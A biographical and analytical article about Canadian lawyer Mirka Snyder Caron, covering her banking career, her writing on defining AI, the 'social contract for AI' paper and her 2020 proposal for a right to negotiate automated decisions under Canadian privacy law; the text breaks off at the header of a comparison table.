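# Mirka Snyder Caron: financial-sector lawyer and contributor to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

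## Legal training and career in financial institutions

Mirka Snyder Caron is a Canadian lawyer who has worked for three large banks and, more recently, a life insurer. She has also written an article on artificial intelligence (AI) in banking, which grew out of a master's thesis, and two 2020 papers on AI with Abhishek Gupta, co-founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that promotes understanding of AI ethics. One of those papers responded to an invitation from Canada's federal privacy regulator. There is a public record of her mainly because of this writing. Her career is less well documented, and most of the information about it comes from two short professional profiles that agree with each other but cite no documents.

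### Education and admission to the bar

Snyder Caron's speaker biography for The AI Summit New York, a business conference on AI, lists an LLB and a Juris Doctor in common law from the University of Montreal, followed by an LLM in international banking law and finance, with distinction, from the University of Edinburgh. Her profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, lists the same degrees. Neither source gives the years.

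The Université de Montréal offers two first law degrees because Canada has two systems of private law, which governs contracts, property and liability between persons. The LLB covers the civil law used in Quebec, and the Juris Doctor covers the common law used in the other provinces. In Quebec, a judge starts from the relevant article of the civil code and interprets it, and earlier judgments guide the court more than they bind it. The common law is a body of rules that judges have built up case by case, and lower courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them. Legislatures can override judges in both systems. According to Wiki Law School's *Université de Montréal Faculty of Law*, the faculty wants its students to be proficient in both kinds of law.

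The division between civil law and common law affects a bank lawyer's daily work. Banking is a federal subject, so one Bank Act applies across Canada. But a guarantee that a customer signs in Montreal falls under the Civil Code, while the same guarantee signed in Toronto falls under the common law.

To practise, a law graduate must be admitted by a provincial professional body, which also disciplines its lawyers: the Barreau du Québec in Quebec, the Law Society of Ontario in Ontario. The Law Society of Ontario's *Lawyer and Paralegal Directory search* lets anyone check whether a person holds, or once held, an Ontario licence. Snyder Caron's two profiles don't mention a law society or a year of admission. Her job titles suggest that she has been licensed somewhere, since a company's counsel gives legal advice, but they do not identify the province.

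### Banks, then an insurer

Both profiles name the same three banks: National Bank of Canada, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) and Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD). Only The Org describes her jobs there, and it gives no dates. At National Bank, based in Montreal, Snyder Caron held legal positions across regulatory affairs, retail banking, corporate affairs, business intelligence and litigation. At RBC she was senior legal counsel in innovation, and at TD she was senior counsel for privacy, cybersecurity, data and fraud. The order in which the profiles list the banks suggests that she worked at National Bank first and TD last. If so, her work narrowed over time from general banking law towards data. She also held her post at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute before 2023.

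According to The Org, she became assistant vice-president for privacy and compliance at Foresters Financial in April 2023. The conference biography gives the same title and lists her for a session on 6 December 2023 about bias and discrimination in lending decisions, which is the last firm date for her in the post. It is less certain whether she still holds it. The Org's profile uses the present tense, but it is undated, and such profiles often stay unchanged after someone leaves the job.

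Foresters Financial's *Legal, privacy, accessibility* identifies the parent body as The Independent Order of Foresters, a fraternal benefit society and international financial services provider. Such a society sells insurance to its members and has no shareholders, but its legal duties towards customers are much like those of any other insurer.

Compliance lawyers turn outside rules into internal ones, check that staff follow them and answer to the regulator when something goes wrong. Privacy lawyers decide what personal information the firm may collect, for what purpose, who may see it and what to tell customers about it. Large financial firms often combine the two jobs. At RBC, the chief privacy officer leads a global team of privacy and compliance officers and oversees the bank's regulatory compliance programme, according to *Caitlin Siostrom, CIPP/C*, a biography from the IAPP, an association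 of privacy professionals. At Foresters, one person has been both chief compliance officer and chief privacy officer since 2013, according to The Org's *Ian Collins*. That person's team concentrates on market conduct (how a company sells its products and treats its customers) and on rules against money laundering.

An insurer's privacy work is also difficult because the files are so intimate. Foresters Financial tells customers in its *Privacy notice* (2025) that it gathers personal information from application forms, agents and brokers, and later transactions. The information it holds includes medical records. Its *Consumer privacy notice* lets customers in the United States request a list of the disclosures it has made of those records, with some exceptions. Massachusetts residents may also ask in writing why the company made an "adverse underwriting decision", which means that it refused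 an application, offered cover at a higher than standard rate or ended a policy.

### Automated decisions and machine learning

A duty to give reasons is easy to meet when an employee made the decision and wrote down why. It is harder to meet with automated decision-making, in which software decides about a person with little or no human judgment. How much harder depends on how the software works. If a bank writes a rule by hand, such as refusing a loan when the applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of income, the rule itself is the reason for a refusal.

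With machine learning, the bank instead supplies the records of thousands of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a program adjusts its numerical weights until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. It then uses those weights to score new applicants. Because nobody wrote the rules, someone has to work out the reason for a refusal afterwards. If the bank treated a group of customers unfairly in the past, scores based on its old records can repeat that unfairness.

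Automated decision-making and machine learning are separate ideas, though people often confuse them. A hand-written rule can make a decision automatically, and a loan officer can receive a machine-learning score and still decide for herself. *The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) counts both as AI.

Canadian law on AI has developed piecemeal. According to the law firm Fasken's guide *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2023), Quebec was the first province to overhaul its privacy legislation, and most provisions of the new statute, Law 25, took effect in September 2023. The guide also described then-proposed rules that would require a company to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision. The explanation would have to cover the types of personal information used, where the information came from and the main factors. Fasken presumed that the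 rules would apply to credit decisions. Three years later, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still described Canada's approach as a patchwork of older laws, amendments and guidance. One of the newer pieces is Guideline E-23 from the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, which addresses the risk of relying on faulty models and takes effect in May 2027.

### The article on AI in banking

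Snyder Caron began studying AI in finance well before most of these rules existed. "The Transformative Effect of AI on the Banking Industry" began as her LLM thesis. The article's publication date is uncertain. The AI Summit New York dates it to 2018 and places it in a "Canadian Banking Law and Finance Review", but Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) cite it in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* as appearing in *Banking & Finance Law Review*, volume 34, April 2019.

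The 2019 citation is more reliable. Snyder Caron helped to write it within a year of the date it gives, and it includes a volume number and the journal's correct name. The submission also reprints a long passage of the article, with a footnote to a news story of 27 November 2018. A legal journal is very unlikely to have printed that reference before the end of 2018, although she and Gupta may have added the footnote in 2020. The citation's page range, 79 to 345, is doubtful because 267 pages is far more than a journal article normally fills. Still, April 2019 is the better date, and 2018 may be the year of the thesis.

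The reprinted passage concerns what AI is. Snyder Caron begins by contrasting newer algorithms with older statistical models. She writes that the newer ones are more flexible because they can learn to find and sort patterns without guidelines set beforehand. Her example is natural language processing, in which software works out the meaning of human language from probabilities after processing large amounts of data.

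She then distinguishes "narrow" from "general" AI. Narrow AI makes impressive predictions, but only within one task. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go and beat the world champion in 2017, but it could do nothing else. General AI would move between different datasets, ideas and tasks, and Snyder Caron saw no significant breakthrough in developing it. That was a reasonable view in 2019, but by the end of 2026 a single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write working software and prove new mathematical theorems.

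Banks were already adopting narrow AI when the article appeared. That same month, Buchanan (2019) wrote in *Artificial intelligence in finance*, a review supported by the Alan Turing Institute, that AI was rapidly transforming financial services around the world. Banks now use AI on a much larger scale. The items collected in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) include Bank of America's announcement that clients had used its virtual assistant, Erica, more than 3 billion times, and a Bank for International Settlements working paper on AI agents that manage cash in payment systems.

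### Five definitions in one bill

The rest of the passage is a survey of definitions, and it is the most useful part for a lawyer. Snyder Caron begins with the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which has AI both as a branch of computer science that simulates intelligent behaviour and as a machine's capability to imitate such behaviour. She goes on to a bill in the United States Congress, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, and finds five definitions in it. In her summary, AI could be:

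1. a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, and that can learn from experience and improve;
2. a system that thinks like a human, with cognitive architectures and neural networks as examples;
3. a system that acts like a human, for instance by passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, that approximate a cognitive task;
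5. a system that pursues goals as a rational agent, in software or in a robot's body.

Some of these five definitions describe how a system works inside, others describe how it behaves, and the fourth describes a set of methods.

For the banking industry, she adds definitions from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial standard-setters. The Board defines AI in two ways, as the use of computational tools for tasks that traditionally required "human sophistication" and as the theory and development of computer systems able to do what traditionally required human intelligence. It defines machine learning more narrowly, as a way of designing a sequence of actions that solves a problem and improves automatically through experience with little or no human intervention.

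Two imaginary credit tools show how much the choice of definition matters. One is a scorecard on which bank staff have fixed the points for income, debts and years in the same job. The other is a machine-learning model that the bank retrains every month on new repayment records. Loan officers used to make this judgment, so both tools arguably qualify as AI under the Financial Stability Board's definition, even though the scorecard is little more than arithmetic. Only the retrained model counts as machine learning. It arguably meets the American bill's first definition, because it learns, and the fourth, if judging credit is a cognitive task. It meets the second most easily if it uses a neural network. An engineering choice that makes no difference to the customer could therefore determine whether a law on AI applies to the bank.

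Snyder Caron concludes that an accurate definition of AI with worldwide consent was difficult to provide, and she gives several reasons why nobody had settled on one. The people who use the term, including laypersons, startups, corporate marketing teams, policymakers, and investors who buy young companies for their staff, understand the technology to very different degrees. "AI" had also become a buzzword, more than sixty years after John McCarthy coined it (she gives the year as 1956). She also cites the European debate over whether robots might bear liability as "electronic persons", which she treats as an attempt to predict future developments and set the scope of regulation around them.

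Deloitte also found the term hard to define. In *The new physics of financial services*, it begins its answer to the question of what AI is with "No one quite agrees", and partly blames the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it has become familiar. That habit is a particular problem for definitions like the Financial Stability Board's, which depend on what people traditionally did. For example, after a generation of automatic credit scoring, it is hard to say that lending decisions traditionally need a human.

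The survey shows that people disagree about how to define AI. A legislature can still define it, because a statute needs a definition that works for its own purposes, not one that everyone accepts. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024. The survey does support a more modest concern, that any single definition will cover some harmless software and miss some that matters. Snyder Caron and Gupta reprinted the passage in 2020 for much the same reason, when the privacy regulator asked how Canadian law should define AI.

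## Work with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and the paper on a social contract for AI

Snyder Caron and Gupta prepared that submission for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), which Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded in 2018. The institute aims, according to its *About* page, to give citizens, policymakers and business leaders enough knowledge of AI to influence how society uses it. Most of Snyder Caron's known work on AI outside banking dates from her time there.

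### The institute and its founders

Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) came from India to study computer science at McGill University in Montreal and graduated in 2015. He worked as a software engineer at Ericsson and then as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he also sat on a board that reviewed the ethics of the company's AI work. He ran the institute while working at Microsoft and later joined the Boston Consulting Group. Butalid was associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre, which supports student entrepreneurs.

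The institute grew out of public meetups that Gupta began hosting in 2017. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), participants did assigned readings beforehand, discussed them in small groups and then compared conclusions as a whole group. *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (Akif, 2019) reported that Gupta worried that the important debates were taking place behind closed doors and that public events on AI were mostly lectures. By March 2019 the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 participants, including schoolteachers, students and doctoral researchers in AI. Akif's profile is admiring, and Akif was the institute's director of communications by October 2020.

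Gupta also used the meetups to comment on policy. In November 2017 a first draft of the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for people who develop AI, opened for public consultation. Gupta organised seven meetings, one for each principle, and the institute's team then wrote a report on the draft.

The institute later advised governments in much the same way, combining staff analysis with comments from public workshops. It held workshops on 27 May and 3 June 2020 for its response to the European Commission's white paper on AI (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020). It held another in September 2020 for *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021), a report to the United States National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Comments from these workshops can reveal objections that officials have missed, but they are poor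 evidence of how common those objections are, because people who choose to attend are not a cross-section of the public.

### Snyder Caron's role

Snyder Caron was an associate of the institute by April 2019. On 5 April she spoke at a forum on human rights and AI at Concordia University in Montreal, and the student newspaper The Concordian called her an associate in *AI and human rights forum generates global discussions*. The article doesn't state the year, but the forum began in 2019 and its organisers cancelled the 2020 edition, according to Justicia's online notice *CANCELLED Artificial intelligence and human rights forum* (2020).

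At the forum, Snyder Caron said that AI systems are "just good at narrow tasks", a point she also makes in her article on banking. She discussed nudging, in which software steers people towards a choice by making it the easy one. Her example was Gmail's suggested replies. She said they are convenient, but that people who use them are recycling what they have already written. She also described a system that failed to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it, or with squares over part of the word, and so did not stop.

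According to The Concordian, Snyder Caron said of discrimination that machine learning can adopt the status quo, and that a more diverse group of people entering data could remove a layer of bias. That works where people make judgments as they label the data. It helps much less with data like a bank's old loan records, where the unfairness is in the lending decisions themselves.

Her title varies in the 2020 papers. The privacy submission of 22 March 2020 gives it as "Sr. Associate", while *The Social Contract for AI*, which went online three months later, gives it as "Associate". This is probably because the second paper is older than its online date. AI for Social Good's *Accepted Papers* lists it for a workshop held alongside IJCAI, a large AI conference, in Macao in August 2019. Snyder Caron and Gupta probably left the author line unchanged. The AI for Social Good programme does not list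 the paper among its talks, so they most likely presented it as a poster, if either of them attended.

She therefore became a senior associate between April 2019 and March 2020. She edited the record of two public workshops in February 2020. She also wrote the federal submission with Gupta and is the only named author of *Réponse à la Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec* (Snyder Caron, 2020), a French-language report to Quebec's privacy regulator. Both reports are dated 22 March. The Quebec report is the best evidence that the institute trusted her to speak for it on her own, although it opens with the same three general statements as the federal one and is signed in the institute's name.

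The date of her departure is less certain. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) lists a "full team" of fifteen people that doesn't include her, but this is weak evidence that she had left, because the list covers only the people behind that report. An undated team page from the institute is clearer evidence, since it lists her among the alumni as a former staff member who was by then at RBC. The page lists Gupta at Microsoft, so it dates from before his move to the Boston Consulting Group.

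There is no public account of how Snyder Caron and Gupta met or why she joined the institute. It is also unclear whether the institute paid her or whether she held a bank job at the same time.

### A social contract for a technology

For Snyder Caron and Gupta, a social contract for AI arises when there is "sufficient consensus within society to adopt and implement this new technology". This is close to what mining companies call a social licence to operate, which means that the people affected by a project are willing to let it go ahead. In political philosophy, by contrast, a social contract is a real or imagined agreement that explains why a government may rightfully make people obey it. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "synthetic social contract", for an agreement between people and AI systems.

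Snyder Caron and Gupta hold that the contract can change over time and in its scale and impact. A society that accepts a technology today may reject it once it spreads or its effects become clearer.

Snyder Caron and Gupta argue that developers should care about this for practical reasons. If companies impose AI by stealth, or push unsafe or unethical systems into use, the public may turn against both industry and academic researchers. They think the backlash could take decades to resolve, and that reckless adoption could also seriously harm society.

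The warning is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for restraint than it first appears, because a backlash would fall on the whole field while the profit from a reckless product goes to the company that sells it. A self-interested company may take the profit and let its competitors share the blame. The argument therefore supports common rules, which bind every company at once, better than it supports an appeal to each company's prudence.

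### Four conditions and facial recognition

Snyder Caron and Gupta name four things that developers need if a social contract is to arise:

1. a socially accepted purpose;
2. a safe and responsible method;
3. a socially aware level of risk;
4. a socially beneficial outcome.

Their own example is facial recognition. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists stored for known people. It reports a match if two lists are close enough, based on a threshold the operator sets. An imaginary transit agency that wants to put cameras with this software in its metro stations illustrates what each condition would require.

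The agency would have to state its purpose before switching the cameras on, and someone would have to check afterwards that the purpose had not changed. Suppose the agency says the cameras will look for missing children, and a year later the police ask it to add people with unpaid fines. The change would cost almost nothing because the cameras and software are already in place, and passengers would notice no difference. If the original purpose is public, critics can hold the agency to it.

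A safe and responsible method includes technical standards, due diligence and the ability to interrupt the system. Due diligence here would mean testing the software in the poor light of a metro station and on faces as varied as those of the passengers. At the Concordia forum where Snyder Caron spoke, Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada cited a study in which software identified 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women as men. The figure does not apply to the metro, because guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, but it shows why an agency should not rely on a single average error rate. To interrupt the system, staff would need a way to turn off the matching without closing the station.

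Society can accept some risk, but it has to do so knowingly. If the cameras scan 200,000 passengers a day and wrongly report a match once in every 10,000 scans, they would flag 20 innocent people a day, or about 7,300 a year. The agency could require a closer match before the system raises an alarm, but then it would miss more of the children it is looking for. Passengers can't knowingly accept this trade-off unless the agency publishes both error rates.

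Snyder Caron and Gupta would divide responsibility for the risk among makers, regulators and courts. That is sensible, since none of them controls the whole system, but it can leave a victim with nobody to hold accountable. If guards detain the wrong passenger, the vendor can blame the agency's settings and the agency can blame the vendor's software. Someone has to decide in advance who is responsible for each failure.

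The cameras might have a good purpose and still find no missing children. Snyder Caron and Gupta would use public consultation to settle what counts as a benefit, so the agency would have to report its results and ask whether they justify the cameras. Participants in the institute's February 2020 workshops put facial recognition among the most important uses of AI to consider, along with social credit scores and law enforcement, according to the institute's *Public Feedback from MAIEI Workshops on Privacy Legislations Amendments* (2020).

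The example also shows a problem with the definition. Snyder Caron and Gupta define the contract as consensus to adopt a *technology*, but the purpose people accept is that of a particular *use*. Someone who unlocks a phone with her face has not agreed to let the police search a crowd for it. Defining a separate contract for each use would be clearer.

### How much consensus is enough?

The paper's main weakness is that it doesn't define how much consensus is enough. Suppose that 70 per cent of the metro's passengers support the cameras, and that most of the opponents belong to a minority that the software misidentifies more often. The agency may go ahead if consensus means a large majority, but not if it means that no affected group strongly objects. Both readings fit the definition, and Snyder Caron and Gupta give no rule for choosing between them when groups disagree.

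Two of the four conditions do not help, because they already assume consensus. A purpose is "socially accepted" only if enough people accept it, and the same goes for a risk that society knowingly takes on. The requirement of a safe method depends less on consensus, since engineers can test a system without asking anyone's opinion of it.

Consensus can also be wrong. Most people might accept a system that treats a few people very badly, but their agreement would not make it fair. Snyder Caron and Gupta partly guard against this by requiring safety and a social benefit as well as acceptance. But if the public decides through consultation what counts as a benefit, the majority may control that requirement too.

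They also do not test their ideas empirically. They could have checked whether technologies that met the four conditions provoked less backlash than those that did not. They reply to such criticisms that the paper offers a high-level starting point. That is a fair defence of a workshop paper, and the conditions do work as a checklist for spotting clear failures. For example, it is clear without a survey that an agency that installs cameras in secret has no accepted purpose. The checklist is much less useful when the agency has been open and the public is divided.

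The institute's workshops did not fill this gap. The two sessions in February 2020 had 73 registrants, and the record that Snyder Caron edited lists its authors only as "Montrealers". On whether AI needs its own rules in privacy law, the record includes the reasons people offered and one conclusion for the group, but not how many people agreed.

### Rahwan's algorithmic social contract

Iyad Rahwan, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used the idea of a social contract in more detail two years before the Macao workshop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) starts from the "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm it does. This arrangement suits an aircraft's autopilot because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. It is not enough for a system that filters the news for millions of citizens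 who want different things, because a single supervisor cannot decide for them.

Rahwan proposes an "algorithmic social contract" for such systems, an agreement among the groups that a system affects. These groups would have to agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. For example, a self-driving car that gives too much weight to its passengers' safety shifts risk onto pedestrians. Rahwan wants tools that let the public express its expectations in a form engineers can build into a system, and ways to measure whether the system meets them.

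Rahwan and his colleagues had also built a tool to survey the public on what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma, and had collected more than 30 million decisions. A survey this large can show where people disagree, which Snyder Caron and Gupta's four conditions cannot, but it does not determine whose view should prevail. Rahwan presents the project as an agenda and describes existing efforts as limited.

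In the metro, Rahwan's approach would have the agency and its passengers agree on how many wrongful stops are tolerable for each child found, then measure whether the cameras stay within that limit. Snyder Caron and Gupta first ask whether the cameras should be there at all. Rahwan's approach is more useful to an engineer who has to set the threshold, while their paper makes it easier to reject the project. Under either approach, if people still disagree after the surveys and consultations, someone with the authority to decide must do so, usually the legislature in a democracy.

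## The 2020 submission on Canadian privacy law

Canada's federal Parliament sets most of the rules on how companies may use personal information, mainly through the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). In early 2020, Snyder Caron and Gupta advised the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees PIPEDA, on how to reform it for AI. Much of their advice was conventional, but they also made the unusual proposal that anyone unhappy with an automated decision should have a right to negotiate with a human.

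### PIPEDA and the consultation

PIPEDA dates from 2000 and covers personal information that companies handle in the course of business. It always applies to federally regulated companies such as banks. A province can replace it for most other companies by passing a similar law, as Quebec has done. Under PIPEDA, a company must normally tell people why it wants their information, obtain their consent and collect only what that purpose requires.

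Machine learning makes these duties harder to meet. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explained in its *Consultation on the OPC’s Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) that a company struggles to state in advance what it will use data for, because it may not know until software has found patterns in the data. Developers also want a lot of data, while the Act requires them to collect little. Enforcement was weak too, because the Commissioner could not issue binding orders or fines.

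The consultation opened on 28 January 2020 and closed on 13 March. In February the Commissioner's office invited the institute to comment at a closed roundtable and in writing. The cover of the written submission is dated 2 March 2020, which is more plausible than 22 March because the consultation had closed by then. The introduction refers to 12 proposals, probably by mistake, since the Commissioner's paper has 11 and the submission answers 11. *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report* (Cofone, 2020), which the Commissioner commissioned from a McGill law professor, also gives the number as 11.

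### Why negotiate instead of object?

The Commissioner's third proposal was a right to object to automated decisions, modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

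Snyder Caron and Gupta thought the word "solely" made such a right easy to evade. A company can appoint a token human to approve whatever the software recommends, then claim that a person made the decision. Even a conscientious reviewer may start doing the same after months of seeing the software get things right. A company may also not notice that a decision is automated if the AI is hidden inside a service it buys.

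Their second concern was complexity. People can't easily contest a decision if they don't know whether a fairer one was possible, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the system can't help them much. Correcting the data may not be enough either, because the influence of someone's records on a trained model is spread across its numerical weights, and engineers can't simply look up the wrong entry and change it.

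They also doubted that human decisions are necessarily fairer, since people can be prejudiced and inflexible, but a human decision-maker does offer a chance to respond. Their example was South Korea, where job applicants were taking classes to learn which expressions interview software scored highly. An applicant can watch a human interviewer's face and adjust an answer, but the software gives no such signals.

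This argument overstates the contrast with European law. As the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out, Article 22 also lets people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision in some cases where automation is allowed. The submission adds an employee with real power to change the result, and advice to the customer on how to get a different one.

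Snyder Caron and Gupta also considered a "right to reasonable inferences", which the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019. If a company drew an unreasonable conclusion about a person from data, such as that they were likely to miss payments, this right would let the person challenge the logic behind it. Snyder Caron and Gupta replied that reasonableness is partly subjective and that businesses should be free to draw even unreasonable inferences if they are lawful. A bank could not raise a mortgage rate because of a customer's ethnicity, but it could add social network data to its credit scores if research showed that this improved accuracy, even if some conclusions seemed wrong to the customer. They accepted that the bank might need consent and that such data can contain proxies, which are harmless-looking details that stand in for a trait like ethnicity.

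### The procedure and the three-part test

The procedure starts before any decision, when the company identifies its software as an automated system, explains how it works and what will happen to the data, and asks for consent. The customer then supplies only the data the decision strictly requires. A customer who is happy with the result simply proceeds.

If the customer is unhappy, the software may show the reasons for the decision and the main factors, along with contact details for an employee. That employee must be able to read the software's findings and have some control over the decision. The company can also offer to run the software again with data from the customer's other accounts or profiles, but must first make a new disclosure and get consent for that one decision.

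Snyder Caron and Gupta set a minimum test for the negotiation, which has three questions:

1. Can the employee verify and guarantee that the software's decision does not rest on illegal discrimination or a violation of privacy or other rights?
2. What factors determined the result, and do they appear reasonable, both objectively and subjectively?
3. Where possible, what further information or action would change the result and let the customer make a contract with the company?

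The second question is hard to reconcile with their case against a right to reasonable inferences. They rejected that right because reasonableness is subjective and companies need room to be unreasonable, yet their own test includes a subjective question about whether the factors are reasonable. The two positions could be compatible if reasonableness is a subject for discussion and not a legal limit on the company. But they also describe the test as reaching a "successful score or result", which sounds more like a standard the company has to pass. The submission doesn't explain what happens if the employee finds a factor lawful but unreasonable.

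### A refused loan

A hypothetical case shows how the right might work. Nadia, a self-employed electrician, applies on a bank's website for a $15,000 loan to buy a van. The software gives her a score of 610, below the bank's minimum of 640. The bank tells her that an unpaid telephone bill lowered her score by 20 points and irregular deposits lowered it by 25, though real models do not always divide a score this clearly. Nadia asks to speak to someone.

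The loan officer first has to rule out illegal discrimination. Nadia's file is not enough, because the model might use her postal code as a proxy for ethnicity even if it doesn't use ethnicity directly. The officer needs tests that compare the model's decisions across groups of applicants. Without them, no employee can honestly give the guarantee required by the first question.

They then discuss the two factors. Nadia shows that the telephone company billed the wrong person and has cancelled the debt. Restoring those 20 points brings her to 630, which is still too low. Her invoices also show that her yearly income is steady and that her deposits are irregular only because clients pay when a job ends. If the officer accepts this, she gets the other 25 points back and qualifies with 655.

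If the officer doesn't accept the invoices, the third question still applies. The officer might tell Nadia that two years of tax returns or a smaller loan would be enough. She has no right to approval, since Snyder Caron and Gupta state that negotiation need not produce a better decision. But a token reviewer with no power to depart from the score would have refused her again without telling her what would be enough.

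### Who would benefit, and who would pay?

A second electrician with the same score and the same mistaken bill might assume that the bank is right and never call, and he would get no loan. Negotiation works best for people who are confident, fluent and free during office hours, and they often already do well with banks.

The submission does not answer this objection directly, but some of its other recommendations would help. It calls for civic and non-profit agencies to help consumers use their rights, because otherwise too many vulnerable people would have to notice problems on their own. It also suggests that when a customer seeks a remedy for a breach, the company should have to prove that it complied with the law. Both ideas would do more for people who complain than for those who stay silent. If Nadia's bank learned that it was scoring cancelled bills as debts, it would be better for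 the bank to correct every affected file.

Negotiation could also introduce new unfairness that the test would miss, because its first question covers the software's decision and nothing in it covers the employee's. A loan officer who bends the rules more readily for people of a similar background could make lending unfair even if the model had been carefully tested. The bank would need to record the results of negotiations and compare them across groups too.

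Cost is easier to manage, at least for large firms. If a bank's software refuses 100,000 applications a year, a tenth of the applicants ask to negotiate and each case takes half an hour, the bank needs 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time employees. For a start-up with 24,000 refusals, the same assumptions give 1,200 hours, which could be most of one employee's year in a company of five. Snyder Caron and Gupta acknowledge that a very small firm lacks a multinational bank's reserves, and that compliance costs could discourage investors. Writing about human-rights rules for AI in general, they reply that companies that ignore public expectations face costs anyway from lost customers, damaged reputations and lawsuits. They also favour tax incentives and a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms can try out a product while they learn to comply.

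Limiting which decisions qualify would reduce the burden further. Participants in the institute's February 2020 workshops suggested weighing a decision's impact on people and the sensitivity of the data. The submission's procedure has no such threshold, so it could apply to a discount on shoes as well as to a mortgage. In their summary, the participants endorsed a right to object "and/or" a right to negotiate "and/or" a right to reasonable inferences, without choosing negotiation over the others.

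An exception for standard contracts could weaken the right considerably. Snyder Caron and Gupta would leave non-negotiable contracts as they are, but many consumer loans and insurance policies use standard terms. The exception does little harm if it covers only the wording of the contract, because Nadia could still argue about whether she qualifies. If it also covers the decision to offer the contract, companies could avoid the right by declaring their offers non-negotiable.

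### The other recommendations

Snyder Caron and Gupta wanted to keep PIPEDA's technological neutrality, the principle that a law sets the same rules whatever technology a company uses. They proposed putting specific rules for AI in regulations or a binding code of practice, which the government can amend faster than a statute. Drawing on Snyder Caron's survey of definitions, they advised against a strict legal definition of AI and suggested defining "systems" of connected software, databases and tools instead, because they thought an algorithm does little harm until someone connects it to data or to a device such as a camera. Putting the specific rules outside the statute is sensible, but it mostly moves the problem of definition to the regulations. For example, the drafters of a regulation on machine-learning credit scores would still have to decide which scores it covers.

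Snyder Caron and Gupta would keep consent as the general rule, although they admitted that nobody had shown an efficient way to make it meaningful even for simple products. Companies would have to use plain language, and perhaps video, and test whether people understood what they were agreeing to. A short test might catch someone who had not read the terms, but it would do little for a customer who understands them and has no other provider, a problem Snyder Caron and Gupta also recognised. They opposed importing the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets companies process some data without consent, because they found that the public distrusted its vagueness.

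They also wanted the law to require privacy by design and human rights by design, so that engineers build in protections from the start. Companies would test a product before selling it, first on volunteer employees and then on volunteer customers. But they warned against a simple ban on bias. Heart attacks, for example, are more common in men than in women, and a medical system that ignores the difference may work badly.

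The Commissioner had also asked for power to inspect companies without waiting for a complaint. Snyder Caron and Gupta agreed, but wanted procedural protections. The regulator would first give the company preliminary findings and a reasonable time to fix any problems, and would keep it anonymous at this stage. If the problems remained, the regulator would open a formal investigation in which the company could respond, challenge the findings and appeal on errors of law. This would encourage companies to cooperate, although a company that expects a warning first has less reason to comply before an inspection.

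### What Canadian law did next

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada received 86 submissions and published its recommendations in November 2020 as *A Regulatory Framework for AI*. The office agreed with the institute on several points. It would keep PIPEDA technologically neutral, require companies to design for privacy and human rights, and allow proactive inspections. It also wanted to drop the word "solely", since companies could add a human role just to evade the rules.

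The office recommended a right to a meaningful explanation and a right to contest an automated decision. It explained that objecting is all or nothing, while contesting lets a person dispute a decision and remain a customer. This resembles the reasoning behind the right to negotiate, but it isn't evidence that the submission influenced the office. In the main text, the office doesn't name the institute and cites the GDPR as the model for the right to contest. Contrary to the submission, the office recommended an exception to consent for legitimate commercial interests.

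Parliament has since considered three bills to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020, contained a right to an explanation of automated decisions, according to the Library of Parliament. It died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Bill C-27 followed in June 2022 and died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. It also provided for an explanation, but gave no right to have a human review the decision. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the bill should also let a person review automated decisions, as in Quebec, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

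The third attempt, Bill C-36, came on 15 June 2026. Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows that it adds the missing step. If software makes or assists a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, the company must explain the decision on request and let the person make written representations to an employee who can review it. The bill counts inferences about a person as personal information and would replace the Privacy Commissioner with a new commission as the regulator of private companies. It also contains a legitimate-interest exception to consent, against the institute's advice.

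The official status page for Bill C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), recorded no second-reading debate before the summer recess. On 19 September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the fall session would decide the bill's fate.

Quebec acted sooner. Its Law 25, which began as Bill 64, lets people submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review an automated decision. The three versions differ as follows:

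| | Institute's proposal (2020) | Quebec's Law 25 | Bill C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
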